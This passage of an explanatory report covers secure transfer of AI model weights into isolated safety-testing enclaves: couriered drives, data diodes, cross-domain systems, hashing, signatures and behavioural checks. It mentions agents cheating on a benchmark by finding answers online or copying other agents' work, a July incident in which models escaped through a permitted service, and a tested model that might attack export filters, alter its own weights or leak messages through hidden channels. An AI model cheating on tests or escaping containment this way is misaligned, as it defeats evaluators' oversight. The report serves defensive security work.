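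Working offline also makes some tests more reliable. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can update software documentation after a change to the code, and the correct answers are public. In an audit of an earlier version, agents had found the original answer online in 31% of runs. In another 6%, they had copied other agents' earlier work, because the agents shared a machine. Cutting off the internet prevents the first kind of cheating but not the second, so the evaluator also has to reset the environment before every attempt.

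*DoGBench* and *FutureSim* still allow a connection to the companies that run the models. An evaluator who has the weights inside the enclave can remove that connection too. But the enclave can't reproduce the variety of the real internet, so an agent that fails to break into five imitation websites might still succeed against a real one.

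## Carrying the package across the boundary

The package now has to travel from the developer to the evaluator's isolated network. People can carry it in on drives, or the evaluator can send it through a data diode or a cross-domain system. A diode or cross-domain system usually covers only the last few metres, from a machine just outside the enclave to one inside it, so the package may still travel most of the way on drives.

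### Encrypted drives

The developer's staff copy the encrypted package onto new drives, then read it back and check every hash against the manifest. The decryption key travels separately, preferably after the evaluator has confirmed that the drives arrived intact. The developer can also split the key so that no single employee holds all of it, which Thiergart and colleagues suggest as one way to enforce dual authorisation for operations on the weights. At least one of the two approvers must be a "custodian", the most heavily vetted grade of staff.

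Encryption protects the files but not the drive they are on. A drive contains a small computer with its own software, and someone who had the drive for an hour might alter that software or swap the drive for a lookalike. The altered or substitute drive could then attack the first machine it is plugged into. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal the tampering, because the files would be unchanged.

Tamper-evident seals can help show whether someone has opened the package in transit. The developer's staff put the drives in a case with numbered seals and send the numbers and photographs to the evaluator by another route. If a seal is broken or has the wrong number, the evaluator's staff don't plug in the drives. A seal can't keep anyone out, however, and a skilled attacker may be able to open and reclose one without leaving a mark.

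Two people should stay with the case for the whole journey, so that an attacker would have to bribe or deceive both. At every handover, they record the time, place, seal numbers and signatures in a custody log. If the log has a three-hour gap that nobody can explain, the evaluator should refuse the drives and ask for new ones, because drives cost very little compared with the model.

A drive that has been connected to a classified system should not come out again. Malware or a careless user could have copied secrets onto it, and it is hard to be sure that a solid-state drive is completely erased. The evaluator therefore keeps the drives and eventually destroys them. The same rule makes sense for an unclassified enclave that holds secret test questions.

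Drives preserve the air gap and work well for large packages. Staff can write 2 TB in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, and the courier's journey takes the same time for 70 TB as for 2 TB.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that passing removable media between two systems briefly bridges the air gap, and that malicious insiders and outside attackers have both broken into air-gapped networks this way. Moving files by hand also skips the filtering, detailed logging and origin checks that a good cross-domain system performs, unless staff add them. The drives should therefore go to the staging area first, not straight into the enclave.

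### The delivery to Los Alamos

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The briefcases held the weights of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* in April 2026. The laboratory wanted the model for research, not safety testing, but delivering weights for a test on an isolated network involves the same physical task.

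According to Vox, scientists first used the model for many kinds of research, and in August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so that they could use it for weapons research. In a statement dated 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only that the machine had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". If Vox's order of events is correct, the weights probably entered the classified network inside the computer, without a second courier delivery.

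The move cut off several research projects running on Venado. The laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified science. An evaluator faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. GPUs that have processed classified questions can't easily go back to ordinary work, so the evaluator needs to decide beforehand which ones it can spare.

Guards and locked briefcases protect against robbery but do little to stop an employee from copying the drives before departure or tampering with them afterwards. Neither Vox nor the laboratory mentions encryption, seals or a separate route for keys, so the case is evidence that developers will hand-deliver weights but is less useful as a guide to doing it well.

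People at several sites can use a single delivered copy of a model. Scientists at two other nuclear laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, have access to the model on Venado. A developer that agrees to deliver weights to one site should therefore ask who can reach that site's computers from elsewhere, and put the answer in the signed record.

### Why the SL5 draft requires drives

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires drives for large transfers out of the zones that hold the weights, even when the two organisations could set up a fast encrypted link.

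The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical members include security engineers from leading AI developers, government security specialists and data-centre companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It thanks security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily agree with everything in the draft.

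Under the draft, each weight enclave must be inside a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Any transfer above the draft's limit on outgoing data must be carried on encrypted physical media, and a full copy of a large model would always exceed that limit.

The rule is a heavy burden on developers that want to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may become infeasible, and they speculate about carrying updates between sites once a day. A developer that delivers one checkpoint to an evaluator makes a single trip, so the rule burdens it much less.

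Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether the rule is necessary. For other traffic between sites, the draft allows network links protected by at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. They don't know whether even this would be secure against a hostile state over long distances, and they ask for evidence. Until someone provides it, drives are the more cautious choice for the weights.

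The draft standard is less helpful on the journey itself, requiring "appropriate physical safeguards" for the drives but leaving organisations to decide what those are. It is also written for a developer's own facilities, and every site on the network has to meet all its requirements. These include shielding against radio emissions and construction based on US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. A developer that applied the standard consistently could deliver weights only to an evaluator with similar protection. Government agencies that already have such rooms would meet these requirements much more easily than a small private evaluator.

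An evaluator might also struggle with the rules inside a weight enclave. All code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs there, and interactive coding is forbidden. Researchers who study a model's activations would have to wait for approval every time they changed their code.

### Data diodes

A common type of data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other. Since the receiving end has nothing to transmit with, no software flaw can make it send data out.

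GCSB's *Diodes*, part of the security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, explains that a diode makes it harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to get information out. Malware that came in through the diode could not report what it had found or receive instructions based on its reports. It could still delete files or falsify scores, because neither requires a return path. Altered weights would also pass through, because a diode doesn't examine what it carries.

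New Zealand requires a "high assurance" diode on any one-way gateway into a network classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. GCSB also advises agencies to monitor the volume of data passing through, because a sudden change may indicate an attack. Transferring a multi-terabyte model will look like such a change unless the people monitoring the gateway know when to expect it.

The lack of a return path also rules out TCP, the protocol computers normally use to send files. TCP sends a file in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived so that the sender can repeat anything missing. Those acknowledgements can't get back through a diode. The sending machine has to use a simpler protocol, such as UDP, which transmits packets without waiting for a reply. It also has to send slowly enough for the receiver to keep up, because the receiver can't signal it to slow down.

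With terabytes of data, even a very reliable link will probably lose something. If each packet carries 1,500 bytes, a 2 TB package needs about 1.3 billion of them. Where *p* is the chance of losing any one packet and *N* is the number of packets:

chance of a complete first pass = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If the link loses one packet in a billion, *pN* is 1.33 and the chance that every packet arrives is 26%. A single missing packet spoils a weight file, and the receiver cannot ask for it to be resent.

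The simplest solution is to send everything two or three times and let the receiver fill the gaps in one pass from another. Adding redundant packets sends less data. For example, the sender can compute one extra "parity" packet from the contents of every 100 packets, and the receiver can use it to reconstruct any single packet missing from that group. This adds only 1% to the transfer. The table shows the chance of receiving a complete 2 TB package if packets go missing independently.

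| Loss rate | Average loss in one pass | One pass | One pass with parity | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1.3 packets | 26% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1,333 packets | Almost 0% | 93% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 133,333 packets | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 99.9% |

Packets often go missing in bursts. If the receiving machine freezes for a tenth of a second on a 1 Gbit/s link, it misses about 8,300 packets in a row. That would wipe out dozens of neighbouring groups, which one parity packet per group couldn't restore. The sender can avoid this by interleaving the groups, so that packets from the same group travel more than 8,300 places apart and such a burst removes at most one from each.

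Any remaining errors affect only individual shards. At a loss rate of one in a billion, a 17 GB shard has about a 99% chance of arriving complete in one pass. Staff inside the enclave can use the hashes to identify a damaged shard, and a colleague at the sending machine can resend it in just over two minutes at 1 Gbit/s. If the evaluator runs the machines on both sides of the diode, its staff can do this without contacting the developer.

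The speed of the link matters more as the package grows. These are the times for a single pass at full speed, for one 16-bit checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, five such checkpoints, and five that include the data needed to resume training:

| Link speed | 2 TB | 10 TB | 70 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 9.3 days | 65 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 22 hours | 6.5 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 2.2 hours | 16 hours |

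A 1 Gbit/s diode is fast enough for one model, even if the evaluator sends everything twice. Sending 70 TB twice would take nearly two weeks, which could use up almost half of a 30-day access period. Carrying the drives into the staging area and then into the enclave would be much faster, but the enclave would lose the diode's protection.

### A data centre built around diodes

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes a whole facility with diodes in its design, which would run trained models while protecting them from the most capable hostile states. The data centre would divide its systems into strictly separated parts, use one-way diodes, and control exchanges between the parts with formally verified protocols. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only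 the inputs tried. Such proofs are easier for simple systems, so the design leaves out every feature it doesn't need.

RAND believes proven technology is enough to build such a centre now. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029 and point out that current AI chips don't meet all their requirements. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's centre would only run finished models on fixed software, while the SL5 draft also has to accommodate training and research. Still, RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its estimate has not yet been tested against the problems that turn up during construction.

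RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. The fixed software would be the biggest constraint on safety testing. An evaluator could repeat a classified set of questions there but would struggle to add new tools or fine-tune the model.

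### Cross-domain systems

A cross-domain system checks what passes between two networks, which a diode alone can't do. It may contain diodes, filters, malware scanners, logs and a process for approving releases. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats "cross domain" as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows. NCSC discourages organisations from thinking of the system as a single box. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the result as a pipeline of functions that each add some confidence in the data.

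The UK guidance, published in May 2026, largely replaces an older set of 13 principles for new systems, and the NCSC is also phasing out its original patterns for importing and exporting data. Product brochures may still refer to the old principles. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), for instance, matches the company's equipment to them. An evaluator should therefore compare a product with the current guidance and the evaluator's own planned data flows.

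In a typical import, the system confirms who is sending the file, then performs a protocol break, ending the incoming network connection, extracting the data and sending it onwards over a new connection. This stops attacks that rely on malformed network traffic, because the original traffic never reaches the enclave. Next, filters check that the file is of a permitted type, scan it for malware and, where possible, rebuild it in a clean format. The system passes only data that meets the agreed rules.

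The protocol break also removes some messages hidden in the headers of network packets or in the timing between them, which a filter that inspects only the file would miss. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway device that would erase such channels at the edge of an AI data centre. To let auditors check compliance with a future international agreement, taps on every cable would compute hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Bringing in a model doesn't require such a device, but the proposal is relevant to any enclave from which a capable model might try to send messages.

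GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* also requires people designated as "trusted sources" to authorise everything that leaves a classified network through a cross domain solution, and requires the agency to log it. Incoming and outgoing data must use physically separate equipment, with a diode on each path. New Zealand also forbids gateways that send data directly from a SECRET network to an unclassified one, so scores intended for publication would have to pass through a network in between.

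The Australian Signals Directorate wants a cross-domain system to decrypt data so that its filters can examine it, but the developer wants the package to stay encrypted until it reaches the enclave. Giving the system the key would put readable weights on equipment connected to both networks, but without the key the filters couldn't assess the package.

Rebuilding files is no easier. A filter can convert a document to another format and keep the same words, but a converted weight file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, and the model itself changes if the conversion loses any precision. According to Australia's guidance, confidence in filtering falls as data becomes more complex. GCSB observes that gateways to highly classified networks generally carry only highly structured formal messages, a description that could fit a set of test scores but not two terabytes of weights.

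Cost is another reason to use these systems selectively. The Australian Signals Directorate expects one to cost significantly more to run than other systems of a similar size, and it advises organisations to consider using an existing one or doing without. Some organisations may have no choice, because the directorate's *Gateways* (2026) says its cross-domain guidance applies whenever a gateway connects different security domains and at least one is SECRET or TOP SECRET. The gateway also takes on the highest classification of the networks it connects, so the people who maintain it are likely to need clearances.

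AI testing also carries a specific risk that the model will attack the cross-domain system. Such a system runs a lot of software, and the model may be in the enclave because it is unusually good at finding software flaws. In OpenAI's July incident, the models escaped through a service they had permission to use. An export filter would be another such service, and a model that could send it files could look for weaknesses in it. Evaluators can reduce this danger by having people, not the model, choose what goes to the filter, and by accepting only very simple formats.

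### Combining the routes

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by placing the staging area between two diodes, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls a "diode sandwich". The courier's drives plug into a machine outside, which sends the encrypted package through the first diode. In the staging area, staff decrypt and inspect the package, then send only files that pass inspection through the second diode into the enclave.

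The weights are readable during the inspection, but the staging area has no network path to the outside. A tampered drive can infect the outer machine, but the drive itself never connects to the enclave. Nothing from the enclave can reach the drive, so the evaluator may be able to return it to the developer. This design adds a second lossy link and makes the transfer longer. Sending a 2 TB package twice through each diode at 1 Gbit/s would take about 18 hours if the stages ran one after the other.

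Small files that change often, such as corrected test code or an extra dataset, are better sent through a cross-domain system if the evaluator already has one. Its filters can handle them, and staff don't have to arrange a courier for every correction. Evaluators without a cross-domain system can send these files through the same two diodes as the weights.

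## Verifying the files, their source and the model's behaviour

When the package reaches the staging area, the evaluator's staff must confirm that the files arrived intact, that they came from the developer, and that the model behaves as it did on the developer's machines. These need separate checks because an attacker can substitute other weights that arrive undamaged, and even the developer's weights can produce nonsense on badly configured software.

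### Checking every bit

The evaluator's staff start by comparing the hash of every delivered file with the one listed in the manifest. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Staff should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, because checking the listed files won't detect an extra program someone has added to the drive.

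*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a separate hash for each file of a larger model, so that a computer can hash many files at once. For extremely large models, it also suggests hashing portions of files. Hashing portions also makes repairs faster. If a 17 GB shard has only one hash, staff can tell that the shard is damaged but not where, so they have to resend all of it.

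A hash tree combines the hashes of all the blocks of data into one. Suppose the developer divides 2 TB into 500,000 blocks of 4 MB and hashes each block. The software joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 250,000 hashes, then repeats the process. After 19 rounds (because 2^19 is the first power of two above 500,000), one hash remains, called the root. A change to any block changes every hash above it, up to and including the root, so the 32-byte root identifies the full 2 TB.

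The tree also lets staff check one block without the others. They hash the block, join the result to the neighbouring hash, hash the pair, and continue up to the root. They need one neighbouring hash from each level:

proof for one block = 19 levels × 32 bytes = 608 bytes

If the root that evaluators compute matches the developer's, the block is correct. To find a damaged block, they compare their own tree with the developer's from the root downwards and follow the branch that differs. The sender can then resend only that block, which takes about 0.03 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, compared with more than two minutes for a whole shard. Evaluators could use a plain list of all 500,000 hashes instead, since it takes up only 16 MB, but the root is short enough to print in an agreement or read out over the phone.

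A machine that hashes 2 GB per second needs about 17 minutes for 2 TB and nearly 10 hours for 70 TB. The speed depends on the drives as well as the processor, so staff should measure it during the rehearsal.

Checking a random sample of blocks would be faster, but it works only against widespread damage. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows that the number of checks needed grows with the ratio of total blocks to altered blocks. If a faulty drive has spoiled 5,000 of the 500,000 blocks, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker has altered a single block, staff would have to check 475,000 blocks for the same chance, so they may as well hash them all.

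CoSAI recommends comparing the hashes again immediately before the software loads the model. Weights may sit on the enclave's storage for weeks, and in that time a failing disk or a careless administrator could change them. The model under test could also change them if it found a way to write to the storage. Rehashing adds 17 minutes to each start, unless the software computes the hashes as it reads the files. An evaluator that restarts the model many times a day could keep the weights on storage that the test machines can't write to, and rehash them once a day.

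### Checking who sent them

Matching hashes show that the files agree with the manifest. But an attacker who replaces the weights can also replace the manifest, so the developer signs it.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs it. The developer's software hashes the manifest and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The evaluator's software then uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the manifest. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes, and changing a single character of the manifest makes the check fail. One signature covers the whole package, because the manifest contains the hash of every file.

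The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed a common format for this with companies including Google and NVIDIA, and it has existed since June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that holds the list of hashes and a signature over the whole list. The file is separate from the model, so signing doesn't alter the weights, and the format works for models of any type and size.

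Public model catalogues were the first to adopt model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle, where users share models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. A developer can use the same free tools on a private package because the tools run on the developer's own machines.

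Verifying a signature is a calculation that needs no network. But evaluators also need to know that the public key is genuine and that the developer still trusts it, which connected computers usually check online. NVIDIA's instructions, for example, tell users to download the company's public certificate, a file that ties a public key to a named owner, from its website just before verifying. Evaluators should get the key well before the delivery and by a different route, ideally in person when the two owners meet to sign the transfer record. If the key arrives on the same drive as the weights, an attacker could have replaced both.

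The OMS format accepts several kinds of key, and they cause different problems offline:

| Kind of key | What the evaluator must carry in | Main difficulty offline |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The developer's public key | Nothing in the key shows who owns it or when to stop using it |
| Company certificate | The certificate, those of the authorities that vouch for it, and a list of cancelled certificates | The list goes out of date |
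| Public Sigstore service | The certificate, a proof from a public log, and Sigstore's own public keys | The log reveals that the developer signed something, and when |
| Private Sigstore service | The same items from the developer's own service | The developer has to run the service |

Sigstore is a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a developer's training system obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service records the signature in a log, and the developer ships proof of that record with the model. The evaluator can verify the package years later because the proof shows that the signature entered the log while the certificate was valid. The log also helps the developer notice if a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name. A private log is better for an unreleased model.

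Ordinary certificates last longer, but they also expire. An evaluator who repeats a test after two years may find that the software rejects a signature it once accepted, although no file has changed. Staff should therefore record the date and result of the first verification, keep the root hash, and check the files against it from then on. They should also check the clock on the isolated machine, since a wrong date can make an expired certificate look valid.

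If someone steals the private key, the developer revokes the certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should trust it any more. An isolated machine won't receive the notice, so staff can bring in a fresh list of revoked certificates on the day of delivery. The evaluator's owner can also phone the developer's owner, on a number they exchanged in person, to confirm that the key can still be trusted. During the call they can also compare the 64-character root hash.

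For a single delivery, that comparison could replace the signature. The owners' signed record identifies the checkpoint by its hash, so staff only have to compare the delivered files with a record that the courier did not carry. Digital signatures are more useful for the software patches, datasets and corrected test code that follow, because these arrive too often for two senior people to approve each one by phone.

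A signature identifies the holder of the key, who may still have signed the wrong thing. Someone inside the company could alter a checkpoint between training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, so that the two signatures can show whether the files changed in between. Developers can also sign claims about a model, such as its benchmark score, but the signature proves only who made the claim, not that it is true.

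Converted models are another weak point. Liu and Tsai studied the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a format popular for running quantised models on ordinary computers. The original developer may have signed its full-precision weights, but people usually run a smaller version that someone else made from them. Whoever converted the model can sign that version too, but the signature doesn't prove that they converted it honestly. To prove that, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

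None of the 198 collections that qualified for the study recorded enough information to reproduce their files exactly, partly because GGUF has no place to record how the conversion software was built. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing compiler setting and, where needed, the precision used for each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. An evaluator who wants a quantised open-weight model should therefore make it from the developer's signed weights instead of downloading a stranger's version. A developer that quantises its own model for a test should sign the quantised files it ships.

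### Why identical files can give different answers

A model can fail even when its files are intact and genuine. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 downloadable versions of code-writing models from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical numbers each time, so those five weren't corrupted. The quantisation had ruined the models, and they would all have passed a hash comparison.

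Good weights can also perform badly on faulty software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. It also cites tests of companies serving Moonshot's Kimi K2. Some of these companies' deployments matched the reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use.

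Even when nothing is wrong, the same model can answer the same prompt differently on two machines. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at every step, and its software orders the additions for speed. As *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, the 16-bit formats that most models use round more coarsely than 32-bit ones, which makes the differences larger.

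The effect is usually invisible because one token (a word or part of a word) is far more likely than the rest. But if two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The models always chose the most likely token, so there was no deliberate randomness. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems got different answers on at least two of the GPU types. About 1% of the tokens were near-ties, in which the first choice was no more than about 10% more likely than the second, so a 500-token answer would contain about five.

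A single machine can be inconsistent too. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of the additions. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab traced most of the variation to batch size and wrote software that gave the same answer all 1,000 times.

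That kind of software used to be slow. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the existing deterministic modes of two popular inference servers took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while its own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Some developers now build this consistency in from the start, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes for that model's training and inference. Even a tenfold slowdown is acceptable for a verification test of a few hundred prompts.

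These methods remove the effect of batch size on one type of GPU, but not the differences between types. To address those differences, Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions on every GPU and avoided the specialised circuits that calculate differently from one generation to the next. With their software, the answers matched across all three GPU types in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and in the twelfth only one problem differed.

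The simplest solution is to give the enclave the same GPUs and software as the developer's reference machine. When Patodiya repeated part of the Ollama study on a second computer with the same model of GPU and the same software, all 225 answers matched character for character. However, those were small models running on a single GPU. A frontier model may need dozens of GPUs, and communication between them can introduce more variation.

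### Comparing the model with reference answers

For the behavioural check, the developer runs a fixed set of a few hundred harmless prompts at its own site. It saves each answer in a file, along with the probability the model gave to every token, then signs the file and ships it with the package. The prompts must not come from the evaluator's secret test, because the developer will see them.

In the enclave, the evaluator's staff feed their copy of the model each prompt with the developer's answer attached and record the probability it gives to each token. Karvonen and colleagues use this method. Because both copies process the same text, a near-tie between two possible tokens can't make their answers diverge. The method is also typically three to five times faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

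Staff can then calculate one number for the whole test. If p_D is the probability of a token at the developer's site, p_E is its probability in the enclave, and the answers contain *n* tokens in total:

average difference = (1/n) × Σ |log p_E − log p_D|

The result is zero if the two copies agree exactly. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of 0.1 nats means that one copy assigned a token about 1.1 times the probability that the other did.

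The prompts used to check the model's behaviour should include open-ended questions that it answers with less certainty, as well as the languages, long documents, images and computer code that the real test will use. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models 50 times in each configuration, on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one from Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. A question such as "What is the capital of France?" therefore gives very stable results, but it is a poor check because almost any version of the model will give the same answer with high probability.

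The model must receive the same input on both sides of the transfer, including text that users don't see. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard template inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change alone made up to 37.6% of the results diverge, which looked just like a hardware problem. An isolated machine with a wrong clock would have the same fault every day, so staff should use the same fixed date in the prompt on both sides.

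### Setting the tolerance

Unless the hardware and software match exactly, the two sides have to agree on how large a difference in results is acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues set this limit by experiment. They run the model on several configurations they consider correct, such as different GPUs or different ways of dividing the model among them, and measure how far the results differ. They then repeat the measurement with deliberate mistakes. The limit should be above the differences found with the correct configurations and below those found with the mistakes.

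In an invented example, the correct configurations score between 0.01 and 0.02 nats, a 4-bit copy of the model scores 0.08, and the previous checkpoint scores 0.15. A limit of 0.04 would comfortably separate the correct configurations from the other two. The developer should run these comparisons before shipping, because the evaluator doesn't have the other checkpoints. Both sides should write down the limit before the test in the enclave, so that neither is tempted to raise it after a disappointing result.

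The number of tokens needed to detect a mistake depends on how subtle it is. Karvonen and colleagues tested a related measure on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When both sides used the same random seed, the number that determines a model's "random" choices, more than 98% of the tokens matched. They could detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. A smaller change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A few hundred prompts with answers of 100 tokens each would provide far more than that.

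Evaluators who hold the weights can also compare their model's activations with the developer's. The developer uses a shared random formula to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers, and the evaluator repeats the calculation. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights this way from only two tokens. The method requires modified inference software, but evaluators who plan to study activations will need similar software anyway.

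Sometimes the correct and incorrect results overlap. For the largest model in the study, switching to another widely used inference program changed the results about as much as the 8-bit memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison and note that users must decide for themselves whether such a difference is acceptable. Safety testers should usually not accept it, because even small numerical changes can affect scores. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations of hardware and batch size.

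*Token Arena* (2026), which monitors public AI services, compares each service with the original developer's on 1,024 prompts and scores it out of 100. It uses fixed limits to classify the service as faithful (99.5 or above), drifted (between 95 and 99.5), or quantised or modified (below 95). An evaluator can borrow the idea of a middle band that triggers an investigation, but not the numbers, because they depend on how *Token Arena* scales its scores.

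If all the hashes match but the test fails, the weight files are probably not the cause. Staff should first check the date, the prompt template and the tokenizer, then the precision at which the software loaded the weights, and then the GPUs. These checks are much easier with a full record of the developer's configuration. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a label such as "INT4" (4-bit) isn't enough to identify a quantised model, and lists what to record, including the quantisation method, the parts of the model left at higher precision, the version of the inference software and the hardware.

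A behavioural test can't replace the hashes, because a careful attacker could keep a change within the tolerance. Liu and Tsai tried to detect tampering in quantised files using statistics alone, allowing for harmless differences between conversions made on different computers. Their method could not distinguish scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights from those differences, and it completely missed a targeted edit to one part of the model.

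### Checking against the developer's own service

The developer should generate the reference answers on the system it uses to serve or study the model, not from the package it sends. If an employee packs last month's checkpoint by mistake and the reference answers come from that same package, every check will pass. A dishonest developer could still send a weaker model with matching answers, so the evaluator may want evidence of its own. If the model is already public, the evaluator can question the public version through an ordinary account and compare its answers with those of the copy in the enclave.

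Researchers have developed several tests of whether two sources are running the same model, mostly to catch companies that quietly serve a cheaper version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers from two sources and calculate whether the answers could plausibly have come from the same model. With about 10 answers per prompt, their test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. Of the 31 commercial services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

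Tests based on text alone have serious weaknesses. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the same kind of test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and did no better than chance when a service used a substitute model for only one request in five. Differences between inference programs could also cause false alarms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more sensitive method, which checks where each of the service's answers ranks among those a trusted copy would give. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that this method can't reliably tell 8-bit models from unquantised ones.

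A coarser test may be enough to rule out a completely different model. Models are bad at choosing at random and favour certain answers, such as particular numbers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this bias to identify models. An evaluator can ask for one token many times and identify the model from the counts of each answer, without seeing any probabilities.

If the service does reveal probabilities, the evaluator can learn much more. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They repeat this several times for each of two services and average the results. To test whether the gap between the averages could be due to chance, they shuffle the results between the two groups many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

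Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. It scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but was less reliable for LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

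The method can't distinguish a changed model from changed hardware or software, so comparing an enclave with a public service would probably trigger an alarm even if the weights were identical. It is better suited to monitoring the enclave. Staff can send "x" a few dozen times each morning, compare the results with those from the first day, and know within minutes whether an update or a failing GPU has changed the model's behaviour since the last session.

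If a package passes all these checks, it contains the developer's model and the model runs as the developer intended, but the model may still be harmful. If someone planted a hidden behaviour during training, the genuine weights will contain it, and they will still match their hashes and have a valid signature. The reference answers won't reveal it either, unless one of the prompts happens to trigger it.

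## Inspecting files for code that runs on loading

A correctly signed file may still contain a program that runs when someone opens it. An attacker could have planted the program on the developer's systems before anyone signed the package. Open-weight models and public datasets also often come from people the evaluator has never dealt with. Even on an isolated network, the program could alter the weights or copy secret test questions into a log that later leaves the enclave. The evaluator's staff therefore check files for such programs in the staging area.

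### How a model file can be a program

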